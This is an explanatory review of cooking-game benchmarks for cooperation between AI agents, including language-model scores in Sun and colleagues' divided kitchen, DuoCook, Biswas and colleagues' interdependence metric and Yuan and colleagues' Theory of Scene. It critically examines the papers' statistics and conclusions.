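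The list would grow quickly. A level 6 patty needs three prepared ingredients and a dish, which makes four jobs for Alice. Even if she finishes each job before starting another, she can do them in up to 24 orders, and more if she can fetch one thing while another is waiting on the board. Writing the lists by hand becomes error-prone, but software could generate them from the recipe and the rules of the kitchen, so the narrow tasks are still manageable.

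Sun and colleagues admit that in richer tasks the lists could only be a sample. The scores would then be most biased against the most inventive agents, because they would lose credit for any good plan not on the list.

Letting both agents reach every station would cause the same difficulty, even with no new ingredients. Either agent could make the pumpkin soup alone, or they could divide the work at any step where an object can be placed on a counter. Each division would need its own pair of lists. Biswas and colleagues avoid the lists by tracing which of one agent's actions made the other agent's actions possible.

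## How language models performed in the divided kitchen

The lists of correct actions in the divided kitchen are short enough to write by hand, and Sun and colleagues used them to score thousands of runs. The same model played both Alice and Bob and attempted each dish ten times, for a total of 50 attempts at each level.

Sun and colleagues first posted the benchmark in February 2025, with results for ten models. A May version added DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length in writing before it answers, and the conference version in November covers 13 models. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agents delivered the right dish. DeepSeek-R1's figures come from the May version and the rest from the February version. The eleven models in the table all date from January 2025 or earlier.

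| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 44 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 64 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 44 | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
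| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Qwen and Llama names end with the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (With 50 attempts, every rate should be an even number. Sun and colleagues print 6.18 for Llama3.1-70B at level 4 and 2.18 for Qwen2.5-32B at level 5, presumably slips for 6 and 2.)

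With only fifty attempts, the results are quite uncertain. At level 4, GPT-4o finished 17 dishes and DeepSeek-V3 finished 11. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's rate at that level is about 22% to 48%, assuming that ten attempts at the same dish are independent. GPT-4o finished one dish at level 5 and two at level 6, so its apparent improvement is a difference of one dish. DeepSeek-R1's lead at the top three levels is far too large to be due to chance.

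### Long recipes or difficult patties

Sun and colleagues describe a collapse in performance from level 4 upwards and put it down to the models' trouble with long chains of reasoning. Some decline would occur even if no step became harder, because a single bad step can spoil a dish. Suppose a pair gets each collaborative action right with the same probability *p*, and one error ruins the dish. If the dish needs *a* such actions, then

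success rate = pᵃ, so p = (success rate)^(1/a)

The second form turns each published success rate into an implied reliability per action.

| Level | Collaborative actions | GPT-4o, implied *p* | DeepSeek-R1, implied *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 97% | 100% |
| 2 | 5 | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 95% | over 99% |
| 4 | 9 | 89% | 98% |
| 5 | 12 | 72% | 93% |
| 6 | 17 | 83% | 93% |

If GPT-4o had stayed at 97%, it would have finished 76% of the dishes at level 4 and 60% at level 6. It actually finished 34% and 4%, so accumulated small errors explain only part of the decline. The calculation is crude because it ignores Bob's actions and the pair's ability to correct some errors within the time limit.

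DeepSeek-R1's results count against the idea that each step gets harder as recipes get longer. Its implied reliability drops between levels 4 and 5 but stays there at level 6, which needs five more actions than level 5. The drop may instead come from something about patties, since levels 3 and 4 are soups and stews and levels 5 and 6 are all patties. The published results can't separate the two explanations because all the dishes at a level share one workflow. Testing a long stew and a short patty would separate them.

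### Did the models memorise the easy dishes?

Larger models did much better than small ones at the lower levels but hardly better at the top. Sun and colleagues concluded that the gains come mainly from memorised patterns rather than reasoning. This inference is weak because nearly all of the ten original models were at or near zero on the patties, and a success rate of zero can't show partial improvement.

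Progress completeness, which gives partial credit, improved with model size. At level 6 it was 4.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 14.3% for the 14B model and about 19% for the two larger ones, so the gain stopped at 32 billion parameters. Llama3.1's score rose from 7.5% to 17.7% with size. Even the larger models didn't get far, since a pair scores 18.5% on a level 6 dish if Alice makes four correct actions and no wasted ones while Bob does nothing.

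A general improvement would also show up first on the short dishes. Raising *p* from 70% to 85% increases the success rate on a dish with two collaborative actions from 49% to 72%. On a dish with 17 such actions, the rate rises from 0.2% to 6%, which an experimenter could easily miss in 50 attempts.

It is also unclear what the models would have memorised. A model might have learned from cookbooks to slice a pumpkin before baking it, but Bob already has the recipe, and no cookbook describes a kitchen where the chef can't reach the chopping board. One could test the claim by giving the ingredients and stations invented names, which should hurt a model's performance only if it relied on familiar food rather than the rules.

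DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence against the claim. DeepSeek made it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, so the two had largely the same text to memorise. With extra training in reasoning, R1 had a success rate of 82% at level 4 and 30% at level 6, compared with 22% and 6% for V3.

Reasoning training didn't help every model this much. o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, succeeded more often than GPT-3.5 at level 1, but at level 2 it finished one dish while GPT-3.5 finished four. The level 2 result conflicts with Sun and colleagues' claim that o1-mini collaborated better than GPT-3.5 on the simpler tasks.

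DeepSeek-R1 used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. The time limit is a number of steps in the kitchen, so long deliberation doesn't lower the score, though it does cost money. If the ratio was the same at every level, DeepSeek-R1 used about eight times as many tokens per finished dish as GPT-4o at level 4, and two and a half times as many at level 6.

### People in the same kitchen

Sun and colleagues recruited ten volunteers in five pairs and gave each pair two randomly chosen dishes from each level. That makes ten runs per level, compared with 50 for each model. The volunteers used a screen that showed the same information as the models' prompts in a more readable form. They finished nearly every dish, with little decline from level 1 to level 6.

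In the May version, each pair of people also had a limit of 10, 15 or 20 seconds per step to talk, think and choose an action, and they could now speak instead of typing. An action counted if the player said it aloud in time, and entering it into the game wasn't timed. The table compares the 10-second and 20-second conditions with DeepSeek-R1.

| Level | DeepSeek-R1, success | People, 10 s, success | People, 20 s, success | People, 20 s, initiating score | People, 20 s, responding score |
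|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| 3 | 98 | 90 | 100 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| 4 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 44 | 90 | 90 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| 6 | 30 | 90 | 100 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

With ten runs, a rate of 90% means one run failed. Time pressure mostly led to wasted actions. At level 6, cutting the time per step from 20 seconds to ten lowered progress completeness from 95.1% to 85.6%, but pairs still finished nine dishes out of ten.

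Sun and colleagues write that people consistently outperform the models. By the May version, this was true only from level 4 up, because DeepSeek-R1 had caught up on the first three levels. People were still far ahead on the patties.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because volunteers got to know the kitchen over several dishes, while a model began every run with no memory of the last. A fairer test would use only each pair's first dish, or let the models keep notes between runs.

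The human scores also give a realistic ceiling for models. At level 6, human pairs with 20 seconds per step finished every dish with an initiating score of 87.5. A model that scores in the high eighties at that level therefore makes requests about as well as people do, and a score below the maximum doesn't necessarily mean that anything went wrong with the dish.

### Asking and answering

Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters scored higher on responding than on initiating. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill at following instructions.

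The small models' results fit this explanation, because small models follow instructions less reliably and didn't show the same pattern. But they failed at nearly everything, so their scores could hardly have differed much in either direction.

Training in following instructions explains the human results less well. People also responded slightly better than they initiated, in 16 of the 18 combinations of level and time limit, but the difference was usually between half a point and four points, much less than for the models. A simpler explanation for the human difference is that Bob has the harder job, since he does the planning while Alice mostly gets a list. This difference between the jobs must also account for some of each model's gap between the two scores.

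In Yadav and colleagues' imaginary company, o3 asked for information well but answered others badly, the reverse of the pattern in the kitchen. This counts against instruction following as the main cause, because if it were, models that follow instructions well should also respond well in other tasks.

*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* compared models of different sizes on the same benchmark, and its results also depended on whether the models got clear instructions on how to collaborate. Bob's prompt tells him to direct his assistant but not when to make each request. Some of the apparent weakness at initiating collaboration could therefore come from this gap in the prompt.

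Swapping the jobs would help distinguish between these explanations. If Alice did worse once she had the recipe and made the requests, the cause would be the knowledge and planning that job demands. If Bob still did worse, the cause would be something about his stations or his prompt.

### Why later requests fail

To find out where requests go wrong, Sun and colleagues looked at the five actions Alice uses to slice an ingredient and pass it over for a level 3 soup. For each action, they picked five situations from earlier games in which that action was the right one to ask for next. They then ran four models on each situation 20 times with the usual prompt, which gave 500 trials per model from only 25 different situations.

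All four models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. The models' own earlier mistakes don't fully explain the later failures, because the experimenters chose the situations by hand. Most errors were requests that came too early or repeated something Alice had already done. Errors became more common as the recipe went on, more so in Llama3.1-70B than in GPT-4o.

One possible cause is that Bob's recipe is too coarse, since its first step covers all five actions. Sun and colleagues therefore rewrote the recipes to give each action its own numbered step. Scores rose, so having to break the step down was part of the problem. But scores still declined from the first action to the last, so it was not the whole explanation.

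In the next experiment, Sun and colleagues moved the action Bob should ask for to step 1 of the recipe, whatever its proper place. When the right request was to put a pepper on the chopping board, the recipe began with that step, and picking up the pepper came fifth. Performance rose sharply, and most of the decline disappeared. This rules out the possibility that the later actions are harder to ask for in themselves, since a model that fails to request the cutting when it is step 3 can request it when it is step 1.

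Sun and colleagues conclude that models favour whatever comes early in a sequence and lose track of long ones. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. An agent that ignored the kitchen and always asked for step 1 would get full marks on every rearranged recipe. In the original order, it would get the first action right and then keep asking for it. So the improvement on rearranged recipes doesn't show that the models were better at keeping track of their place. The rearranged recipes also make no sense as instructions, since they put the pepper on the board four steps before anyone picks it up.

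A more useful change would be to keep the steps in their original order and delete each one once Alice has done it, so that the next action is always at the top of the list. If that also removed the decline, designers could fix much of the problem with a few lines of ordinary code. The software is already a plausible cause, because Bob's memory lists only his own completed actions, and Alice performs all five of the actions in question.

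The May version analyzes attention in two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. Attention is the weight a language model gives to each part of the preceding text as it produces a token. Sun and colleagues divided the prompt into five or six parts, including the rules for collaborating, the recipe and the state of the kitchen. They added up the attention each part received from the first token of the answer, then compared successful and failed attempts at levels 1 and 5.

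Success at making requests correlated with attention to the rules for collaborating and the recipe. Success at responding correlated with attention to the same rules, the state of the kitchen and the conversation. The pattern was similar in both models and at both levels. But these correlations could arise because easier situations both improve answers and change how attention is distributed.

Sun and colleagues got better evidence by altering the models' attention in cases that had failed. Between 35% and 64% of those cases improved. In the cases that improved, the information was already in the prompt and the model was able to use it, so the failures weren't due to missing knowledge or a complete lack of ability. But some of these cases might have improved without the intervention, because the open models chose words with some randomness, and running a failed case again can be enough to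 produce a better answer. Both models also belong to the same family, so the result may not hold for others.

### What newer models have overtaken

Language models have improved considerably in this kitchen since GPT-4o scored 34% at level 4. DeepSeek-R1 more than doubled that score within months of the first results, and in 2026 *Beyond Task Success* tested teams from three model families and reported high success rates. More capable models now do better on the harder dishes as well as the easy ones. Researchers have turned to how teams succeed, because the 2026 teams still wasted actions and left requests unmet.

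Nobody has shown that newer models have stopped asking too early or too often. The position and attention experiments used models from 2024, and a model that reasons for longer before each request might keep track of its current step much better.

Current models struggle when they have to read the kitchen from a picture. *DuoCook*, from October 2026, has 20 kitchens in a 3D game engine. At each decision, the model gets an overhead image of the kitchen with a labelled grid over it. It also gets text listing the recipes, the waiting orders and what the other cook is doing, but not where the stations are or what is in the pots. The model names an action and a grid square, and the engine moves the cook there. Simulated time stops until the model responds.

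Each game lasts 4,000 steps. Four orders arrive at regular intervals, and each expires after 3,000 steps. Five models and a simple program each played every kitchen once. The program has the location of everything and always takes the job that looks most urgent.

| Player | Orders completed | Kitchens with a correct delivery | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 18 of 20 | 84.7% |
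| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 16 of 20 | 75.6% |
| Simple program | 21.3% | 14 of 20 | not graded |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5% | 8 of 20 | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 5 of 20 | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 6 of 20 | 49.7% |

A command is valid if the action is possible and the chosen square is on or right next to the correct station. Nearly half of the models' games in the main condition ended without a correct delivery, and no player ever completed all four orders.

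Claude Opus 5 chose valid commands more often than Qwen3.8-27B but completed fewer orders, so something besides invalid commands limited its score, and vision errors don't explain all of the results. The researchers didn't test the kitchens without images or with the station positions written out, so the contribution of vision remains unmeasured. They also ran every model at low reasoning effort. DeepSeek-R1 gained so much from long reasoning in the text kitchen that these models may also score higher with more reasoning.

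Cutting the instructions from about 3,600 words to 440, which also removed the information about the other cook, reduced GPT-6 Astra's completed orders from 31 to 21 out of 80. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's total fell from ten to three, and the other three models' totals barely changed. A notebook in which the two cooks could record what they had seen helped some models and hurt others. GPT-6 Astra completed 28 orders with it and 31 without it. None of these differences is statistically reliable with one game per kitchen.

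Three of the 20 kitchens separate the cooks completely, so every dish needs a hand-off. GPT-6 Astra completed seven of the 12 orders there (58%), compared with 31% in the other 17 kitchens, although the divided kitchens might be expected to be the hardest. The simple program completed one of the 12, because it passes things over the counter only when it has nothing else to do. Twelve orders are few, and a single model was controlling both cooks. Still, the need to pass things across a counter clearly did not keep GPT-6 Astra's overall score down.

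## Tracing which actions made the partner's actions possible

Biswas and colleagues use a program that goes through the record of a finished game and picks out each moment when one agent's action set up an action by the other. They look for these hand-offs because either agent could make a soup alone in Counter Circuit, so a served soup doesn't show whether the agents passed anything over the counter.

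### One onion, from dispenser to pot

The program first translates the game into facts and actions, as used in planning theory. At each step it records which facts are true and rewrites each player's move as an action with preconditions and effects. A researcher has to choose the facts and write the translation for each new game, but the analysis that follows is always the same.

Suppose cook A is near the onions in Counter Circuit, and cook B is across the central counter, near the pot.

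| | Action | Must be true first | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picks up an onion from the dispenser | A's hands are empty | A is holding the onion |
| 2 | A puts it on the counter | A is holding the onion, the counter is empty | the onion is on the counter, A's hands are empty |
| 3 | B picks it up | the onion is on the counter, B's hands are empty | B is holding the onion, the counter is empty |
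| 4 | B drops it into the pot | B is holding the onion, the pot has room | the onion is in the pot, B's hands are empty |

Action 2 puts the onion on the counter, and action 3 can't happen unless the onion is there. When one agent's action makes another agent's action possible like this, the two actions form an *interdependence*. Here, A is the *giver* and B is the *receiver*. Action 3 also makes action 4 possible, but B performs both, so they don't form an interdependence.

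Putting the onion down is also a *trigger action*, meaning one whose effect could be a precondition for something the partner does. It counts as a trigger even if B never takes the onion. Comparing triggers with completed pairs shows how often one agent set something up that the other didn't use.

The formal condition for an interdependence is

add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action)

Read literally, this requires all the effects of the first action to be preconditions of the second. The onion example would then fail, because action 2 also empties A's hands, and B doesn't need A's hands to be empty. Biswas and colleagues list only the onion's new position as an effect in their version of this example, so they evidently mean that one matching fact is enough.

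An interdependence is *constructive* if the object's final state is part of the goal and the object does not go in a loop. A loop occurs if the giver later gets the object back in the same state, or if the receiver had already held it in that state. Here the onion ends up in a served soup, A never gets it back, and B had never held it before, so the game contains one constructive interdependence.

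### Onions that don't count

If A puts the onion down and then picks it up again, there is a trigger but no interdependence, because both actions are A's.

If B takes the onion, carries it to another counter and leaves it there until the game ends, A and B have formed an interdependence. It isn't constructive, because the onion's final state is "on a counter" and the goal is a served soup.

The loop test matters when the onion reaches the soup. Suppose B takes the onion and puts it back on the counter, and A then picks it up and carries it around to the pot. This creates two interdependences, one in each direction. The first fails because A, the giver, gets the onion back unchanged. The second fails because A, now the receiver, had held the onion before. The count is zero even though the soup contains the onion, which is correct because A did all the useful work.

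An object can come back in a different state, though. If A passes B an empty dish and B returns it full of soup for A to serve, both hand-offs count. The program also has to track each onion separately. If it treated all onions as one object, B would fail the loop test whenever it had carried any onion earlier in the game.

In a constructive interdependence, A's action made B's action possible, but B may not have needed the help. B could have walked to the dispenser instead. The count therefore measures how much the two agents used each other's work, which in Counter Circuit is not the same as how much they had to.

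### Four trained agents and four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested four game-playing agents, none of which uses a language model. Each was trained with a different method for producing an agent that can work with a partner it has never met. The methods, FCP (from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*), MEP, HSP and COLE, all create a varied group of partners through self-play, then train one agent by trial and error with partners from that group. They differ mainly in how they vary the partners. MEP adds a reward for variety among the partners, HSP creates partners with particular preferences, and COLE concentrates on partners the agent works with badly.

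The agents played Forced Coordination, where both cooks must help make every soup, and Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. In Counter Circuit, each agent played with a scripted partner that only put onions on the central counter. In both kitchens, each also played with a copy of itself, with models trained to imitate human players, and with people. The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. Players could see the whole kitchen but couldn't send messages.

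The table gives average results with human partners. "Ignored" is the share of the humans' trigger actions that the agent did not follow up on.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: reward | Constructive pairs | Ignored | Forced Coordination: reward | Constructive pairs | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
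| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, so a team's points in Counter Circuit were a poor indicator of how much its members used each other's work.

The first correlation is close to a matter of arithmetic. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs at least four hand-offs, three for onions and one for a dish. A soup is worth 20 points, so the number of constructive pairs should be at least a fifth of the reward. For all four agents, it is a fifth to within 2%. Counting hand-offs in this kitchen is a good check that the program works, but it adds almost nothing to the reward. (If single games followed the same rule, the correlation would be nearer 1 than 0.81. Biswas and colleagues don't say how many games it covers.)

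The result from Counter Circuit is more informative. COLE and its human partners served nearly four soups per game and made about one constructive hand-off for every two soups. If they had passed every onion over the counter, they would have made three hand-offs per soup.

Productive teams also tend to get higher raw counts, because a hand-off is constructive only if the object reaches the goal. In Counter Circuit, COLE has the highest count and FCP one of the lowest. But FCP, which served the fewest soups, made the most constructive hand-offs per soup, at about 0.9, compared with 0.7 for HSP, 0.5 for COLE and 0.4 for MEP. Comparisons between teams should therefore report both the raw count and the count per soup.

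### Same reward, different amounts of cooperation

In self-play in Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, or six soups, but COLE's two copies made 10.23 constructive pairs and HSP's made 1.82. FCP earned 60 points, or three soups, with no constructive pairs, meaning that neither copy used anything the other had put down.

It is unclear which games these figures come from. The 2025 version of the paper labels them as results of the best-performing teams, while the conference version, published in March 2026, labels the same numbers as averages. No single game can contain 10.23 hand-offs, so the rewards may come from the best games and the counts from all of them. The self-play figures for Forced Coordination fit this explanation, because COLE's reward of 200 requires ten soups and at least 40 hand-offs, but its count is 30.43. The gap between COLE and HSP is large enough that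 it is probably real, but the two teams may not have earned equal rewards in the games that produced the counts.

Biswas and colleagues also write that unproductive interdependences outnumbered constructive ones in every self-play result from Counter Circuit. That is true for MEP and HSP, but not for COLE, which had fewer unproductive interdependences (6.58) than constructive ones, or for FCP, which had none of either kind.

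### When the partner keeps offering onions

The scripted partner gives an agent no reason to distrust it, because it keeps putting onions on the counter and the agent only has to pick them up.

COLE ignored 89% of these onions and earned 36 points, while MEP ignored 76% and earned 43.33. HSP and FCP ignored every onion and earned no points.

A preference for working alone doesn't explain why HSP and FCP scored zero, because an agent working alone could still have served soup in Counter Circuit. Both had served soup when paired with copies of themselves, so something about this partner stopped them from cooking at all. The counter covered in onions may have looked unlike anything they had met in training. Biswas and colleagues describe the result as a failure to recognise cooperation, but HSP and FCP failed at the more basic task of playing the game.

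COLE's games contained 0.60 constructive pairs on average. For MEP, the conference paper has 0.83 in its table and 1.83 in its text. The 2025 version has 1.834, so the table is probably wrong. The conference version also includes an estimate of how many pairs there would have been if the agent had played its part in the strategy. The estimate is 4.4 for COLE, 6.6 for MEP, and zero for HSP and FCP, whose teams served nothing. Serving nothing would not make a true upper limit zero, so the estimate seems to depend on how many soups each team actually made.

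The averages may also cover fewer games than the papers report. The earlier version reports average rewards over 20 runs, and the later one reports the same averages over 50. If every soup is worth 20 points, an average of 43.33 is impossible over 20 or 50 games but possible over six.

With human partners, the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of trigger actions in Counter Circuit. Some of these actions may not have been offers. A person may put an onion down just to free a hand for a dish, and the program counts this the same way as an invitation. Forced Coordination gives a rough idea of how common such cases are. Nobody there can serve a soup without accepting what the partner puts down, yet the agents still left about 40% of human triggers unused. Some of those would be spare onions or items still on the counter when time ran out. The excess over 40% in Counter Circuit is better evidence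 that agents overlooked help, and it is large for all four agents.

### What a low count means

Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Certifying cooperation*, object that a low count can mean either that the team had no need to cooperate or that it needed to and failed. Biswas and colleagues could interpret their counts because they had worked out by hand which of their two kitchens required cooperation. Doing this by hand is easy for two small floor plans but impractical for thousands of generated ones.

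Molinghen and colleagues automate this step in a different game. Agents cross a grid with coloured lasers that kill any agent of another colour. An agent of the laser's colour can stand in the beam and block it while a teammate walks past. For each generated grid, a logic solver checks whether the team can win within a set number of steps without anyone blocking a beam for a teammate. If the team can't, winning requires cooperation.

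They then trained agents with five learning algorithms. After training on 500 grids, an average of 81% of agents reached an exit on new grids that the team could win without help. On grids that required help, the average never exceeded 29%, and the whole team escaped in at most 0.4% of games. The agents had learned to collect the reward for their own exits and almost never helped each other.

When cooperation is required, whether reward is a good measure of teamwork depends on what earns the reward. It worked in Forced Coordination because the game rewards only served soups. A score with partial credit can rise without any cooperation, even in a kitchen that requires it. Under progress completeness, for example, Alice can get credit for the three correct actions of slicing a pumpkin before she has passed Bob anything.

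### Paying agents for hand-offs

If ordinary training produces agents that work side by side, one remedy is to reward hand-offs directly. Biswas and colleagues retrained FCP, MEP and HSP with

reward = task reward + 0.3 × teaming reward

where the teaming reward comes from constructive interdependences. Training lasted five million time steps. With the extra term, the agents made more and more constructive hand-offs as training went on. With the task reward alone, the number hardly changed. Both versions earned about the same from soups.

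The loop test is essential because without it, two agents could pass one onion back and forth and collect a bonus each time. The goal test also prevents agents from earning bonuses for onions that never reach a soup.

Biswas and colleagues conclude that agents can learn to cooperate without doing worse at the task. Their curves are equally consistent with the agents having learned hand-offs that achieved nothing. Passing onions over the counter in this kitchen is supposed to save time. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of tests for groups of learning agents that includes Counter Circuit, describes the possible gain in efficiency as large. If the new hand-offs had saved much time, the task reward should have gone up.

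The experiment was preliminary, and the published results are learning curves. A better test would pair the retrained agents with the scripted partner again. They should pick up the onions they used to ignore if they have learned to use a partner's work, but would probably do no better than before if they have learned only a routine that suits their training partners.

### Good teams with few hand-offs

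In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) divide coordination in a shared kitchen into three parts. Agents should work in parallel on jobs that one agent can do efficiently, work together on a job when that is faster or necessary, and keep out of each other's way throughout. Constructive interdependence measures only the second part, working together on a job.

Working in parallel can be the best plan, as when one cook chops the tomato for a salad while the other chops the lettuce. Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of planning agent, two of which couldn't represent a job shared between two cooks. On the simplest recipe, in the kitchen with the fewest barriers, all five did about equally well. In a kitchen divided by a counter, those two failed because they couldn't plan to pass things across. The meaning of a low hand-off count therefore depends on whether the kitchen requires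 hand-offs.

Keeping out of the way is even harder to see in the count. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues observed that agents trained in self-play usually went round in only one direction and kept walking into human partners until the humans gave way. In Cramped Room, the agents always took the same route to the serving point, even with a person standing in it, and people learned to stay clear. The humans did most of the coordinating in these games, and none of it involved a hand-off.

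The definition of interdependence could in principle cover making room for a partner, because a cook who leaves a square meets a precondition for the partner to step onto it. But a constructive interdependence requires an object that ends up in the goal, which here is a soup. This excludes both freeing a square and B clearing counter space for A's next onion.

Wang and colleagues measured this kind of trouble separately by counting *shuffles*, actions that undo the previous one, such as stepping left and then right. Pairs of their best agents, which inferred each other's current job by watching how the other moved, averaged one shuffle per game and finished in 35 steps. Pairs that always took whatever job they could finish soonest averaged 17 shuffles and 71 steps. Counting hand-offs can't replace this measure, because two cooks who spend half the game dodging each other may pass as many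 onions as two who never collide.

With some partners, an agent should make no hand-offs at all. In one *Melting Pot 2.0* scenario for Counter Circuit, the partner never moves. A sensible agent notices this and does everything itself. An agent that kept putting onions on the counter for it would show more cooperative behaviour but serve less soup.

Hand-offs can waste time even with a willing partner. In Cramped Room, a lone cook needs four actions to get the first onion from the dispenser into the pot. If that cook, A, instead passes the onion to B, who is standing below the pot, the pair needs ten. A picks up the onion, turns to the counter above, puts it down and steps out of the way. B then moves over, turns to the counter, picks up the onion, moves back, turns to the pot and drops it in. The onion arrives later, but the hand-off is constructive by every test in the definition, so the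 pair scores one and the lone cook scores zero.

The measure is still useful, though it should not be a target to maximise. It detects something that reward misses, and it works for any kind of player because the program needs only the record of actions and states. *Beyond Task Success* applies a measure of interdependence to language-model agents.

Adding time to the measure would fix much of the problem. Whenever A is holding an onion, a search program could compare how soon the soup would arrive if A passed the onion over or carried it. A hand-off would count only if it was the faster choice. The first onion in Cramped Room would not count, but many of those in Counter Circuit should, because they save A a long walk. The same search could count missed chances, such as an onion that A carried round the loop while B stood free beside the pot. This count would settle the ambiguity that Molinghen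 and colleagues point out, because a team with few hand-offs had little need to cooperate if it also missed few chances, but failed to cooperate if it missed many.

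## Open kitchens, division of labour and the choice of partner

The scores from Sun and colleagues' divided kitchen can't show whether language-model agents would work together if they had a choice. *Beyond Task Success* adds layouts that give them this choice, because either agent can finish the dish alone and cooperation only saves time.

The paper treats each run as a cooperative game with a shared result and a fixed number of steps. It checks the record for wasted work, slow responses and unhelpful messages, and tests how well a team still performs when a different model takes over one of the roles. Its method is to count interdependent actions and audit the effect of each message.

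The models came from three families. In the paper, model A as chef with model B as assistant is a different team from the reverse, so three models can form nine teams, three of which are self-play (a model paired with itself). Even successful teams often wasted actions and left requests unmet, and which model played which role mattered a great deal. Prompting the agents to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions (theory of mind) improved some measures but did not reliably remove these problems.

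The abstract does not quantify these effects or separate open kitchens from divided ones. This distinction matters because an unmet request can make a run fail in a divided kitchen but may be harmless in an open one. If Bob asks for a dish in an open kitchen and then fetches it himself because he is closer, the pair has wasted only a message.

### Dishes in 50 steps

In September 2026, Yuan and colleagues went further with an open kitchen, where both agents know the recipe and neither can make requests. The agents choose their actions at the same time, and neither can use a station that the other is using in that step. Both run on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, with its long reasoning switched off. Their prompts differ only in one line, which calls one agent the Chef and the other the Assistant.

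The score is the number of dishes delivered in 50 steps. Each level has 15 runs, three for each of five recipes. The plain agent, ReAct, reasons about the kitchen and takes the most useful action. Focal picks whichever option stands out. CFD rejects any action that rests on an arbitrary convention. Three other methods model the partner: Classic ToM predicts its next action, ProAgent infers its intention, and Hypothetical Minds tests guesses about its strategy.

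In Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, the agent decides before acting whether the roles already divide the work or both agents share it, and whether each job needs both agents at once, exactly one agent, or one agent after the other. It then works out a division of labour for the whole team and takes the part that goes with its role. Two copies of the agent that read the same scene should arrive at the same division.

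| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (plain agent) | 4.93 | 3.47 | 2.13 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 2.41 |
| Focal | 5.40 | 3.07 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 2.43 |
| CFD | 4.80 | 2.47 | 1.80 | 2.33 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| Classic ToM | 5.53 | 4.47 | 2.73 | 3.27 | 1.33 | 1.20 | 3.09 |
| ProAgent | 6.00 | 3.73 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 3.08 |
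| Hypothetical Minds | 4.67 | 5.00 | 3.07 | 3.27 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 3.13 |
| Theory of Scene | 6.47 | 5.73 | 3.40 | 3.53 | 1.67 | 1.20 | 3.67 |

Yuan and colleagues count dishes instead of reporting a success rate because, they write, every method delivers a dish in almost every run. That can't be true at level 5, where the plain agent averaged 0.60 dishes, or nine in 15 runs, so at least six runs delivered none. A success rate would still have distinguished some of the teams.

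Theory of Scene delivered about 50% more dishes than the plain agent, but its lead over the best rival was much smaller. ProAgent beat it at level 4, and Hypothetical Minds beat it at level 6 by 20 dishes to 18. Both gaps are within the noise. To compare methods across levels, Yuan and colleagues divide each score by the plain agent's score at the same level and average the results. Theory of Scene averages 1.67 and Hypothetical Minds 1.49, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 to 0.36. Level 5 has a large influence on these averages because the plain agent delivered only nine dishes there, so 25 dishes count as 2.8.

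Removing the question about roles lowered Theory of Scene's score from 1.67 to 1.45. Removing the question about jobs lowered it only to 1.61, which could be chance. The agents evidently took "Chef" and "Assistant" to mean that the work was already divided, and under the prompt's rules, agents with divided work stay off each other's stations. This partly restored the separation that Yuan and colleagues had removed by taking down the wall. Staying apart prevents collisions, though it may leave one agent with too little to do while the other falls behind.

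Two further results weaken the case for Theory of Scene, at least in the kitchen. When Yuan and colleagues added its two questions to Classic ToM, Classic ToM's score rose from 1.41 to 1.66, so agents that predicted their partner did just as well once they also considered the division of labour. And when they reversed the order of the questions in Theory of Scene, which shouldn't matter, its score fell to 1.51. That drop isn't statistically significant either, but it is nearly as large as Theory of Scene's lead over Hypothetical Minds.

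None of this shows how much the messages helped in the original benchmark, because the walls, the recipe, the requests, the model, the time limit and the score all changed at once. To isolate the effect of the messages, researchers would have to test every combination of walls, recipe and requests, which makes eight kitchens, and use the same model in all of them. The most useful comparison would be between the open kitchen with messages and the open kitchen without them.

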